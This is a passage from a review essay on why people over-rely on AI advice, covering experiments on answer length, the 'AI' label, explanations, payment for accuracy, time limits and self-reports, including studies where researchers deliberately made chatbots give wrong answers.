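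In a second experiment, Langer and colleagues posted a pointless questionnaire to 40 doctors and 40 people picked from the Manhattan telephone directory. Doctors returned it 55 percent of the time when the covering letter had what the researchers considered a normal form, such as a signed request, and 32 percent of the time when it didn't. The pattern was reversed for the people from the directory, who returned it 20 percent of the time with a normal letter and 37 percent of the time without one. The researchers suggested afterwards that the two groups were used to different kinds of letter. If so, what looks right to people depends on what they have seen before, and regular chatbot users may have learned to find a chatbot's usual layout reassuring.

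### Length, explanations, wording and citations

In experiments with language models, Steyvers and colleagues (described in UC Irvine, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. They also found that people generally overestimate how accurate a model's answers are.

The wording of the explanations also mattered. When the researchers changed it to reflect the model's actual confidence, people's estimates of the model's accuracy improved, and they could better tell right answers from wrong ones. People had already been relying on the tone of the answers, and it misled them mainly because it usually gave too little information about the model's confidence.

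An answer's length may also influence people who are thinking about it. In Chaiken's experiment, giving six arguments instead of two influenced only the highly involved people. Petty and colleagues objected that anyone can notice that a message contains many arguments without evaluating them, so even the involved people may have been using a shortcut. A long AI answer could therefore impress someone who cares about the task and believes they have read the answer carefully.

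Explanations and sources seem to affect reliance differently. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that an explanation made people rely more on a model's answer whether it was right or wrong, while sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. With either one, people were more confident in their own final answer, thought the model had justified its response better, and were less likely to ask a follow-up question. Sources can help people who open them, but people who don't open them learn only that the answer could be checked.

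People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, so they must have read at least some of it. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations seemed to help people accept good advice, so they are probably useful in some tasks.

There is less direct evidence that people go by fluency. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that a single fluent, authoritative answer discourages scrutiny and fixes users on the first thing they read. This is plausible, but they did not compare fluent answers with clumsy ones. Nearly all current models write fluently, so fluency may no longer help users choose between answers, even if it still raises their opinion of all of them.

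### The label "AI"

A label can also act as a cue, much as Nass and Moon's participants preferred content on a "specialist" television. *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) tested this in a game played for money, and *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023) describes the design. One player starts with a sum, say £10, and either keeps it or gives it all to a partner, which triples it to £30. The partner then either returns half, leaving each with £15, or keeps everything. Players get a new partner every round, and in one round the first player receives advice based on the new partner's past decisions. The experimenters attributed this advice to either an expert or an AI.

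Simply knowing that the advice came from an AI led the players to rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted the information in front of them and their own assessment, which often left them worse off and had unwanted effects on other people. They received the advice only once, so they had no earlier good advice from this system to justify relying on it.

The result is good evidence that a label can override other information, but doubtful evidence of shallow engagement. Money was at stake, and people must have made their own assessment in order to follow advice that went against it. They may have over-trusted the AI, believing that its advice reflected something they had missed.

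*Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, used a simplified version of the game. Its 71 participants, nearly all young and mostly psychology students, followed advice about equally often whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from another participant. Voorter had wanted at least 104 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the label. Students in 2026 may also know ChatGPT too well for its name to impress them.

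People's expectations of AI also mattered in a lie-detection experiment reported in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024). Participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying. When they relied on a poor AI adviser without knowing how good it was, they did worse than they would have alone. When the researchers disclosed its real effectiveness, their performance recovered. Since information alone fixed the problem, these participants had probably been mistaken about the adviser rather than indifferent to the answers.

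### More detail, more confidence and a missing step

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied longer, more open-ended answers by asking people to plan four events, including a camping trip and an office recruitment event. In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see a plan written by GPT-4. In the second, the researchers chose at random which of 300 people would see one. They had removed an important step from every AI plan.

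People asked the AI for advice more when they were confident in it and less when they were confident in themselves, which supports the claim that expectations guide how people use AI. Those who took or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, probably because the AI's text was long, but they did not check it thoroughly and left out key information. The instructions had warned them that such systems make mistakes, and the most complete plan for each event would win $10.

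In the second study, seeing the advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and their own planning. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so it must have caused the increase. This fits with other evidence that AI advice makes people less willing to say "I don't know". It also shows a weakness of judging an answer by its appearance. Readers can find a missing step only by thinking about what the event needs, and a full page of sensible suggestions gives them little reason to do that.

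### What shallow engagement looks like in logs

Liu and colleagues recorded both how people worked with a chatbot and what they handed in. Their 77 participants, recruited from two universities, had 15 minutes for each task. They ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The GPT-4 chatbot gave a wrong ranking, a summary with 11 errors and travel advice with 20 false details. The researchers had instructed it to defend these mistakes if anyone questioned them.

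A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, each 10 to 60 seconds long, and the researchers found five patterns associated with adopting unusually many or few of the errors.

| Behaviour | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three a minute, sometimes followed by edits |
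| Starting (summary and trip) | No distinct pattern | Read the task page closely at the start |
| Consulting the answer (ranking) | Returned to the chatbot for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
| Editing (summary) | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks | Changed particular words and sentences |
| Hesitating (ranking) | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | Pattern absent |

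Pasting whole paragraphs unread is close to what one would expect of shallow engagement. However, the trip score counted how many of the 20 false details ended up in the plan, so people who pasted more text would tend to score higher even if everyone read equally carefully. Some patterns also involved very few people, such as the hesitation pattern, which only nine showed.

Those nine were also engaged. They doubted the chatbot's answer, but they made the mistake of checking it by asking the chatbot itself. One reported that after a discussion the chatbot "convinced me". Others kept most of its ranking because it seemed fairly accurate, which reflects a belief about reliability rather than indifference.

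Liu and colleagues warn that people with little motivation may look overreliant only because they put little effort into the task. The time limit could also have encouraged shortcuts, and beginners may accept an answer because they have no basis for judging it. A researcher could not use the logs to distinguish Ben, who had little to lose, from Chloe, who over-trusted the chatbot. Liu and colleagues call for experiments that vary these factors.

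### Do cues matter more to people who care less?

No experiment with language models seems to have varied both how much people cared about the task and how strong a cue the answer gave them. Voorter comes closest, testing the ChatGPT label and a time limit both separately and together, and found that neither made a difference. But a time limit reduces people's ability to think about an answer rather than their wish to get it right. The timed rounds also always came second, after people had already practiced.

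The experiments on length, explanations and labels therefore show that cues can affect people, but not that they affect uninterested people most. The older persuasion research predicts that they do. The model from the previous section, in which a user compares the AI's likely accuracy with the effort of solving the problem, predicts something different.

Suppose the user from that worked example has the same acceptance thresholds and judges a polished answer 80 percent likely to be right and a clumsy one 65 percent likely.

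| Stakes | Acceptance threshold | Polished answer | Clumsy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | Solve | Solve |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | Accept | Solve |
| 0.05 | −0.10 | Accept | Accept |

Polish changes the user's decision only when the stakes are moderate. When the stakes are high, neither answer looks good enough, and when there is almost nothing at stake, the user accepts either one. The elaboration likelihood model would instead predict that polish matters most when the stakes are lowest. An experiment that compared only high and moderate stakes could not distinguish the two theories, because both predict that polish matters more to people who care less. It would also need a third group with almost no reason to care.

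## Do people rely on AI less when accuracy pays?

If people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the consequences of a mistake, they should accept fewer wrong answers when accuracy is rewarded. Several research teams have tested this, usually with small bonuses. Three found the expected effect, although one of them combined payment with feedback. A fourth found no drop in overreliance at higher stakes, and a fifth found an increase.

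### One cent or fifty cents per maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the part of their theory about rewards in the fourth of their five studies. The 114 participants looked for the exits of difficult mazes with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Each correct answer earned $0.01 in one half of the task and $0.50 in the other, in random order. Half of the participants saw only the AI's answer, while the rest also saw an explanation highlighted on the maze.

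People accepted fewer wrong answers at the fifty-cent rate than at the one-cent rate. The estimated difference was 0.93, with a 95 percent interval from 0.41 to 1.46, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the estimates are in log-odds, as they seem to be, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about two and a half times as high at one cent as at fifty. The highlighted explanation made a larger difference, 2.47 on the same scale, so making the answer easier to check apparently helped more than multiplying the reward by fifty.

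Every participant experienced both bonus rates, and one cent may have seemed insulting next to fifty. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose this design because people judge a sum of money against a reference point. But the design can't show whether fifty cents made people careful or one cent made them careless. A group with no bonus would have helped settle that.

### Losing a bonus for wrong answers

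Haduong and Smith used the same kind of hotel-review task as Schemmer and colleagues. For each of 16 reviews, participants made their own judgment, saw an AI's prediction, and then kept or changed their answer. The AI was wrong on roughly half of the reviews, and participants did not find out during the task which answers were right.

The first experiment's results come from 85 people. Forty expected a flat payment, and 45 expected to lose part of a bonus for every wrong answer. On half of the reviews, a mistake would cost $0.80 from a bonus of $2, so three mistakes would wipe it out. On the other half, a mistake would cost $0.10 from a bonus of $1, so even someone who got every review wrong would keep some of the money. (In the end everyone received the same pay.)

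The table compares people who could lose money with those who received flat pay. RAIR measures how well people follow correct advice, and RSR measures how well they resist incorrect advice.

| Reviews | RAIR, compared with flat pay | RSR, compared with flat pay |
|---|---|---|
| $0.80 per mistake | Higher | No reliable difference |
| $0.10 per mistake | No reliable difference | Lower |

When more was at stake, people made better use of good advice but were no better at resisting bad advice. By the paper's definitions, the higher stakes reduced underreliance, although Haduong and Smith describe the higher RAIR as a fall in overreliance and a figure caption swaps the two labels. Overreliance stayed about the same on the high-stakes reviews and rose on the low-stakes ones.

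The differences were also tiny. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the groups don't overlap at all, the gain in RAIR was 0.023 and the loss in RSR was 0.021. Final accuracy was 49 percent for people who could lose money and 48 percent for people on flat pay, while random guessing would give about 50 percent. People spent slightly longer on the AI's advice for high-stakes reviews (69 seconds against 63), but the times varied so much that this difference means little.

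There may also be a problem with the ratios. The paper's regression tables list average RAIR as 0.06 to 0.09 and average RSR as 0.07 to 0.09. Taken literally, these figures mean that people adopted advice that contradicted them more than 90 percent of the time when it was wrong and less than 10 percent when it was right. People who could barely tell genuine reviews from fake ones are unlikely to have done this, so at least one of the ratios probably has a different denominator from the one in the definition.

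People who stood to lose ten cents on a low-stakes review accepted more bad advice than people on flat pay, who had no money at stake on any review. This doesn't fit the theory well, because people on flat pay should have been the most willing to accept bad advice. Perhaps the ten-cent reviews felt unimportant beside the eighty-cent ones, as one cent may have in the maze experiment. If so, people respond to how the stakes of a task compare with those of their other tasks, as well as to the sum itself.

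In the second experiment, 76 people did the same task with the words behind each prediction highlighted. High stakes no longer reliably improved RAIR, RSR on low-stakes reviews was again lower than with flat pay, and accuracy stayed at 49 percent. Some participants said afterwards that they had simply guessed, which suggests that paying people to be careful does little if they don't know what to look for.

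### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with puzzles that people can solve with some thought, but that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people think it costs ten. The experiments, including a small online replication, involved 1,372 people and 9,593 answers.

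Participants answered seven puzzles and could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification. Shaw and Nave randomized which puzzles it got wrong, so they could compare how good and bad advice affected the same people.

In Study 1, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those with access opened it for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0 percent when its answer was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Both figures include puzzles for which they never opened it.

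Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of its answers were wrong. People whose chatbot was wrong more often were not reliably less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender. However, participants could not have known that someone had sabotaged the chatbot, and an ordinary chatbot is fairly good at short puzzles. Someone who expected it to be right 95 percent of the time could sensibly accept its answer when a mistake had no consequences. Study 1 shows that people followed wrong answers, but not whether they did so out of laziness or misplaced trust.

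### Thirty seconds per puzzle

Study 2 varied the time available instead of the stakes. Of 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had no limit. Everyone did one randomly chosen puzzle without the chatbot. A time limit makes careful thought harder, and in the cost-benefit model, more effort has the same effect as lower stakes, so people with the limit would be expected to rely on the chatbot more.

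A 30-second time limit mostly did not make people rely more on the chatbot. People with the limit opened it for 49.9 percent of the puzzles, compared with 53.9 percent for the others, and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3 and 74.6 percent). Consulting the chatbot takes up some of the 30 seconds, which may explain why people with the limit did not open it more often.

The time limit did make people worse at the puzzles. On the puzzle without the chatbot, accuracy was 32.6 percent with the limit and 46.9 percent without it. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy was 71.3 percent with the limit and 80.0 percent without it when the chatbot was right, and 12.1 and 20.4 percent when it was wrong. Rushed people whose chatbot was right did far better than unhurried people without a chatbot, which helps to explain why people consult chatbots when they are busy.

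Combining all three studies, Shaw and Nave found that people under time pressure were less likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one, but more likely to reject it and still get the puzzle wrong. The time limit seems to have reduced their ability to correct the chatbot more than their willingness to disagree with it.

### Payment and feedback together

Study 3 comes closest to testing whether people rely less on AI when they care more. Some of its 450 participants earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The others received no bonus or feedback.

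| Puzzles solved | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The override rate more than doubled, from 20.0 to 42.3 percent. People also followed the chatbot's right answers slightly more often (92.2 percent, up from 87.6), so they had become better at telling good answers from bad ones. But people who opened the chatbot still followed more than half of its wrong answers.

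The chatbot's influence shrank less than one would infer from the override rate alone. Without payment or feedback, people did 37.8 points better when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. With both payment and feedback, the gap was 35.5 points. People given both also did better overall, including on the puzzle without the chatbot. This may partly explain the override rate, because someone who can solve a puzzle is more likely to notice a wrong answer to it.

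Shaw and Nave's results cannot show whether people improved because they cared more or because they had learned more, since the same people received both the money and the feedback. Payment raises the stakes, while seeing "incorrect" after following the chatbot teaches people that it makes mistakes. In the earlier example of the faulty tables, payment should make Ben check, because he had little to lose, and feedback should make Chloe check, because she over-trusted the chatbot. Either change would raise the override rate.

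The improvement on the puzzle without the chatbot may not be due to effort alone either. Although there was no AI to learn about, feedback on earlier puzzles also teaches people that the obvious answer is usually wrong.

Four groups would separate the two explanations: one with payment only, one with feedback only, one with both and one with neither. Failing that, comparing the existing groups on the first puzzle alone would help, because nobody had received feedback by then. That comparison would still be imperfect, because people may try harder when they know they will soon find out whether they were right.

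Shaw and Nave also use the feedback to argue that people deferred to the chatbot because of something deeper than a mistaken belief in its accuracy. If that belief were the only cause, they reason, direct evidence of the chatbot's errors should have weakened the deference, yet much of it survived. But participants had little evidence to learn from. The chatbot was available on six puzzles and got about half of them wrong, so someone who opened it half the time would have seen only one or two wrong answers. People also tend to update their beliefs too slowly, as Biswas and colleagues found.

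### Trust and the enjoyment of thinking

Shaw and Nave also measured how much participants trusted AI and how much they enjoyed effortful thinking (their need for cognition), and gave them a two-minute reasoning test. Across the three studies, when participants asked the AI for an answer and it gave a wrong one, they followed it 73.2 percent of the time. In 19.7 percent of cases they rejected it and found the right answer, and in the other 7.1 percent they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

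The table compares people who differed by one standard deviation on each measure, roughly the distance between an average person and someone in the top sixth.

| One standard deviation higher on | Odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it |
|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 4.36 times as high |
| Need for cognition | 0.46 times as high |
| Reasoning test | 0.37 times as high |

Trust had the strongest relationship with surrender, which suggests that over-trust accounts for a good deal of it. But participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot and feeling good about the results may also have led them to report more trust.

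The finding on need for cognition is less robust. In Study 1, people who enjoyed thinking opened the chatbot less often, but once they opened it they were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers. The same was true in Study 2. Need for cognition is also a general trait, so it is a poor measure of how much someone cares about a particular task. A person who loves puzzles may not care about a summary for their manager.

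### Giving up on "I don't know"

Puzzles require people to give an answer, but another sensible response to an unreliable AI is to admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro studied this response in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

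The researchers asked about details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would tend to make up answers. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong. Several stronger models got most of them right, so participants had some reason to expect good answers from an AI.

In Study 1a, people declined to answer 36 percent of questions when they had no AI and 6 percent when they could ask for AI advice. The AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used stored wrong answers instead. In that study, people declined 44 percent of questions without AI and 3 percent with it.

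Studies 2, 3 and 4 added a financial incentive for some participants, who gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Study 3 repeated these terms beside every question, because people in Study 2 had seen them only once. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
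|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Declined to answer** | | | | |
| Study 2 (812 people) | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 3 (843 people) | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 4 (853 people) | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| **Answered correctly** | | | | |
| Study 2 | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3 | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4 | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

With money at stake, people asked for advice less often. The average fell from 5.44 to 4.93 requests out of six in Study 2, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. They also gave more correct answers when AI advice was available.

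These experiments are better evidence about the effect of caring about accuracy than Shaw and Nave's Study 3, because they changed only the stakes. Participants received no feedback, and the advice was the same whether or not they could earn money. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked up answers elsewhere, which could also have raised accuracy. But in Studies 3 and 4, payment made no difference to the accuracy of people without AI, who had just as much reason to look up answers. More likely, payment led some people to trust a memory they would otherwise have abandoned.

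Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more questions, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. The weakening did not appear in any of the three studies. In Study 3, money raised the share of declined questions by 9 points without AI and by 6 points with it, and the 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. They conclude that AI and stakes act largely independently.

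That conclusion depends on whether the increases are compared in percentage points or in relative terms. In percentage points they are similar, but in relative terms the share of declined questions quadrupled with AI, from 2 to 8 percent, and rose by little more than a quarter without it. By the relative measure, money mattered more to people with AI, the opposite of the prediction. Because so few people declined in the first place, it is hard to say which measure is right.

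### Why payment left so much reliance in place

People with AI in Study 3 did badly even when money was at stake. If the accuracy figures are shares of all six questions, people with AI got 16 percent right and 76 percent wrong, losing about 36 cents on average. People without AI lost about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Their confidence helps explain this. In Study 2, with no money at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with AI. With money at stake, it was 38 without AI and 74 with AI. A right answer gained as much as a wrong one lost, so answering made sense for anyone who thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. People who put their chances at 74 percent therefore had no reason to decline, however much they wanted the money.

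Much of the reliance that remained when people were paid for accuracy may therefore have been over-trust. Payment can prompt a person who has doubts to act on them, but someone who sees no reason for doubt will give the same wrong answer however much they are offered. Marcoccia and colleagues are more cautious, and list trust, a lower perceived burden of answering, and the effect of fluent text as explanations that their data can't separate. A confidence rating given without much thought may also reveal little about what a person believes.

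### When higher stakes increased overreliance

The clearest counter-example is in Johnson (2026), a separate paper also called *Raising the Stakes*. Participants counted symptoms in pictures of block-shaped creatures to decide whether each one had an invented bone disease. They judged 40 pictures alone, then judged the same pictures in a different order with an AI that got 28 of them right.

In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild, and people could keep a £1.50 bonus if they got at least 75 percent right. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, and people needed at least 90 percent to keep a £4.50 bonus. Johnson expected the high-stakes group to take more time, make more accurate diagnoses and accept fewer wrong diagnoses from the AI.

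People in the high-stakes group took more time, but they accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses and were no more accurate overall. When people had been right at first and the AI was wrong, the typical person in the low-stakes group kept their answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent in the high-stakes group. That difference just missed statistical significance. Trust in the AI was the same in both groups.

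In the cost-benefit model, higher stakes can only raise the threshold for accepting an answer, so the model cannot produce this result unless people's beliefs also change. Johnson suggests that the pictures were hard enough to leave people unsure of their own judgment, and that under pressure they may have deferred to the AI to share the responsibility. They may also have thought they could not reach the 90 percent target without help.

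The analysis included only 52 people, and the experiment may not have changed how much they cared. When Johnson asked how important the diagnoses were, the typical answer in both groups was five out of five. The groups differed in the size of the bonus, the target and the story about the disease, so it is unclear which of these made the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to treat time spent as a sign of good checking.

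### The results side by side

| Experiment | People | Difference in stakes | Result with more at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, Study 4 | 114 | $0.01 or $0.50 per correct maze | Fewer wrong answers accepted |
| Haduong and Smith, first experiment | 85 | Flat pay, or a loss of $0.10 or $0.80 per mistake | Better use of right advice at $0.80, more wrong advice accepted at $0.10, no gain in accuracy |
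| Haduong and Smith, second experiment | 76 | The same, with explanations | No reliable benefit at $0.80, more wrong advice accepted at $0.10 |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | 450 | Nothing, or $0.20 and a lottery ticket per correct answer, with feedback | Override rate up from 20.0% to 42.3% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 2 | 812 | Nothing, or $0.10 gained or lost | Fewer requests for advice, accuracy with AI up from 10% to 17% |
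| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 3 | 843 | The same, with reminders | Fewer requests for advice, accuracy with AI up from 11% to 16% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 4 | 853 | The same, with automatic advice | Accuracy with AI up from 7% to 14% |
| Johnson | 52 | £1.50 or £4.50 bonus, mild or deadly disease | More time spent, more wrong advice accepted |

Payment seems to help when people can find out that the AI is wrong. Anyone can trace a path through a maze, most people can solve a short puzzle if they think for long enough, and some remember what a football kit looked like. But few people can recognise a fake hotel review, and the block creatures were difficult too. This fits the rule that a check does little good if it is unlikely to catch the error. However, there were few experiments, and the ones without a benefit were also the smallest, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

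### Is ten cents enough to make anyone care?

The sums in these experiments were small, even by the standards of online work. Someone who can earn $12 an hour makes ten cents in 30 seconds. The table shows how much time checking an answer would be worth at that rate of pay if it improved their chance of being right by 20 percentage points.

| Experiment | Gain from being right instead of wrong | Value of checking | Time worth spending |
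|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, low bonus | $0.01 | $0.002 | Less than 1 second |
| Film questions | $0.20 | $0.04 | 12 seconds |
| Puzzles, leaving out the lottery | $0.20 | $0.04 | 12 seconds |
| Mazes, high bonus | $0.50 | $0.10 | 30 seconds |

It is a little surprising that people responded to such amounts at all. They may have treated the bonus as a sign that accuracy mattered, rather than working out what it was worth. A modest effect from bonuses this small is weak evidence of how someone would behave if they could lose their job over a mistake. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that larger sums, or a threat to someone's reputation, might reduce reliance further.

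In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) review 97 studies of people making decisions with AI, all of which recruited online workers, and question more broadly whether money can substitute for caring about the decision. They argue that when someone plays a doctor or a judge for a few dollars, the payment can become the main motive, and the person may give little thought to how important the imagined decision is. Telling people that an invented disease is deadly, as Johnson did, may not change that.

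The review also suggests that researchers have given the question little attention. Only 52 of the 97 studies mentioned a bonus, and researchers usually didn't explain why they chose the amounts. Only 12 discussed how pay might have affected their results. Among the few that varied pay, one found an effect on overreliance, while another found that the amount at stake did not affect people's trust in a model. The two findings are compatible, because someone can check an AI more carefully without changing their opinion of it.

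### Do the experiments create the problem they measure?

If people rely more on AI when little is at stake, ordinary laboratory studies may exaggerate how much they rely on it when more is at stake. Most participants in such studies lose nothing by accepting a wrong answer, and they finish sooner if they don't check it. Vasconcelos and colleagues draw this lesson from their bonus experiment and warn that findings may depend on whether a study pays for accuracy.

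Boredom could add to the effect. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues noted that study participants often face 20 to 50 similar tasks in a row. They asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and pick each person's occupation, with advice from an AI that was wrong one time in five. Some people did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five with at least an hour between them.

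Among people who did all the tasks in one session, the share accepting the AI's wrong answer rose from roughly 47 percent in the first five tasks to 60 percent in the last five, according to the fitted trend. Time per task fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. People whose work was spread over short sessions to prevent this relied on the AI no less on average, and several complained about the number of sessions. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether people had grown tired of the task or had come to trust the AI more. Their experiment varied the schedule rather than the stakes, so it supports the worry about study design but does not confirm it.

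The AI's mistakes are artificial as well. In the experiments on stakes, it was wrong about 30 percent of the time for the block creatures, around half the time for the hotel reviews and puzzles, and nearly always for the films. Marcoccia and colleagues wanted an AI so poor that following it could not count as sensible delegation. But participants didn't know how poor it was, so following it may have been sensible given what they knew. Nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much. Payment might also have less effect with a more accurate AI, since each check would be less likely to find an error.

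Excluding careless participants biases the results in the opposite direction. Haduong and Smith rejected about 75 percent of their submissions, for reasons such as failed attention checks, distraction and using AI to answer the survey questions. Johnson excluded seven of 60 people for low engagement. Researchers do this to get usable data, but the people they remove are probably the ones who cared least, and those who used AI to answer the survey are a fairly clear example of shallow engagement.

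## Does the pattern hold in real work and study?

Outside the laboratory, people use AI for work they would have to do anyway, and a mistake can lose them a client or a good mark rather than ten cents. The main evidence from working life is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. It asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week to describe three occasions when they had used it. Removing vague and repeated answers left 936 examples. In one, a nurse made a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients, and in another, a teacher made a picture about washing hands.

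Lee and colleagues explained critical thinking to participants with examples, such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of some code, and asked whether they had done it on each occasion. Participants said they had in 59 percent of cases. They also rated from 1 to 5 their confidence that the AI could do the task, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the AI's output.

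### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

The table converts the survey's regression results into odds. The last column shows what each difference would mean for someone who otherwise had a 60 percent chance of reporting critical thinking.

| Difference | Odds of reporting critical thinking | 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One point more confident in the AI | 0.50 times as high | 43% |
| One point more confident in oneself | 1.30 times as high | 66% |
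| One point more confident in evaluating the output | 1.36 times as high | 67% |
| One standard deviation more inclined to reflect on work | 1.68 times as high | 72% |
| One standard deviation more trusting of generative AI in general | No reliable difference | 60% |

People who expected the AI to do a particular task well were less likely to report thinking critically about it, which fits the claim that expectations guide reliance. Their general trust in AI made no reliable difference once the analysis included their confidence in it for that task. This suggests that people adjust their expectations to the task, although Lee and colleagues note that the task ratings may already have captured the effect of general trust.

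The result for self-confidence also fits the cost-benefit model, in which people who are better at a task have more reason to do it themselves. Another, more ordinary explanation is that people who know a subject well find more to object to in an answer about it.

### How much the task mattered

Lee and colleagues did not ask people to rate how important each task was, so the regression does not measure task investment. The evidence on importance comes from people's written explanations of why they had or hadn't thought critically. The table shows how many of the 319 people mentioned each obstacle.

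| Obstacle to critical thinking | People |
|---|---|
| They trusted the AI or relied on it | 83 |
| They could not get the AI to improve its answer | 72 |
| They could not judge the answer | 58 |
| The task was trivial | 55 |
| They had no time | 44 |
| The AI's output was only a side part of the work | 14 |
| Checking was not their job | 11 |

When people explained why they thought critically, 116 said they wanted to avoid a bad outcome, 74 said they wanted better work, and 13 said they wanted to learn. One person used ChatGPT to write a pharmacist's professional-development record and double-checked it because a mistake could lead to suspension.

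These answers support the claim that people check less when they care less about the task, but they don't show how strong the effect is. People wrote whatever came to mind, so someone who didn't mention that a task was trivial may still have skipped checking for that reason.

Importance is also hard to separate from difficulty. The trivial tasks included writing social-media posts and summarising meeting minutes, which people probably expect AI to do well. One participant, who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, called this a simple task and wrote, "I knew ChatGPT could do it without difficulty". That person expected a good result and may also have cared little about it, and either reason would have been enough to make checking seem pointless.

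The answers also don't show that people delegate more of the work they find tedious. Every example came from an occasion when someone had already used AI, so the answers left out tasks people did themselves. A worker might use a chatbot for dull expense reports and also for an important job application. To find out whether boredom makes people delegate, a researcher would need to ask about a whole week's tasks, including those done without AI.

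### What self-reports cannot show

People can't report a mistake they didn't notice. If surveyed, the overconfident programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues observed might have described themselves as careful. Lee and colleagues also did not check whether the AI's answers were right, so their results do not measure overreliance. Someone who barely glances at a correct summary has thought little about it but has not accepted a mistake. Someone can also read a wrong answer closely and decide that it needs no changes.

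Participants sometimes confused spending less effort with thinking less critically, particularly when they were happy with the AI's answer. In 79 percent of the relevant examples, they said AI had made it easier to organise and understand information, and in 55 percent they said it had made evaluation easier. Someone who reports less effort in evaluating an answer may have evaluated it just as well with the AI's help, or hardly evaluated it at all.

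The negative correlation between confidence in an AI and checking its work could arise in three ways. High confidence may make people check less. People who check more may also become less confident because they find more of the AI's mistakes. Finally, people who have not checked may give the AI a high rating because it makes their behaviour look reasonable.

About 72 percent of the participants were under 35, and all participants used AI every week. The sample therefore excluded people who had tried AI and given it up, who may have noticed the most errors.

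### Students with a chatbot in place of a tutor

Records of actual conversations avoid some of these problems. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, studied university students who met regularly in small groups led by other students. In some sessions in autumn 2023, a GPT-4 version of ChatGPT replaced the human helpers for 30 minutes while the students took a short quiz in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics or public health. Of the 216 students assigned to use it, 182 did so for at least one question, producing 315 conversations.

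The students followed the AI's advice in 52 percent of the conversations, and nearly half of those who tried it used it for only one question. They usually rephrased the quiz question or asked their own instead of pasting in the original. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the students did not over-rely on AI and thought critically about the problems.

Their own counts support this less well when divided by the quality of ChatGPT's response.

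| ChatGPT's response | Conversations | Student followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) |
| Right but irrelevant | 47 | 2 (4%) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) |

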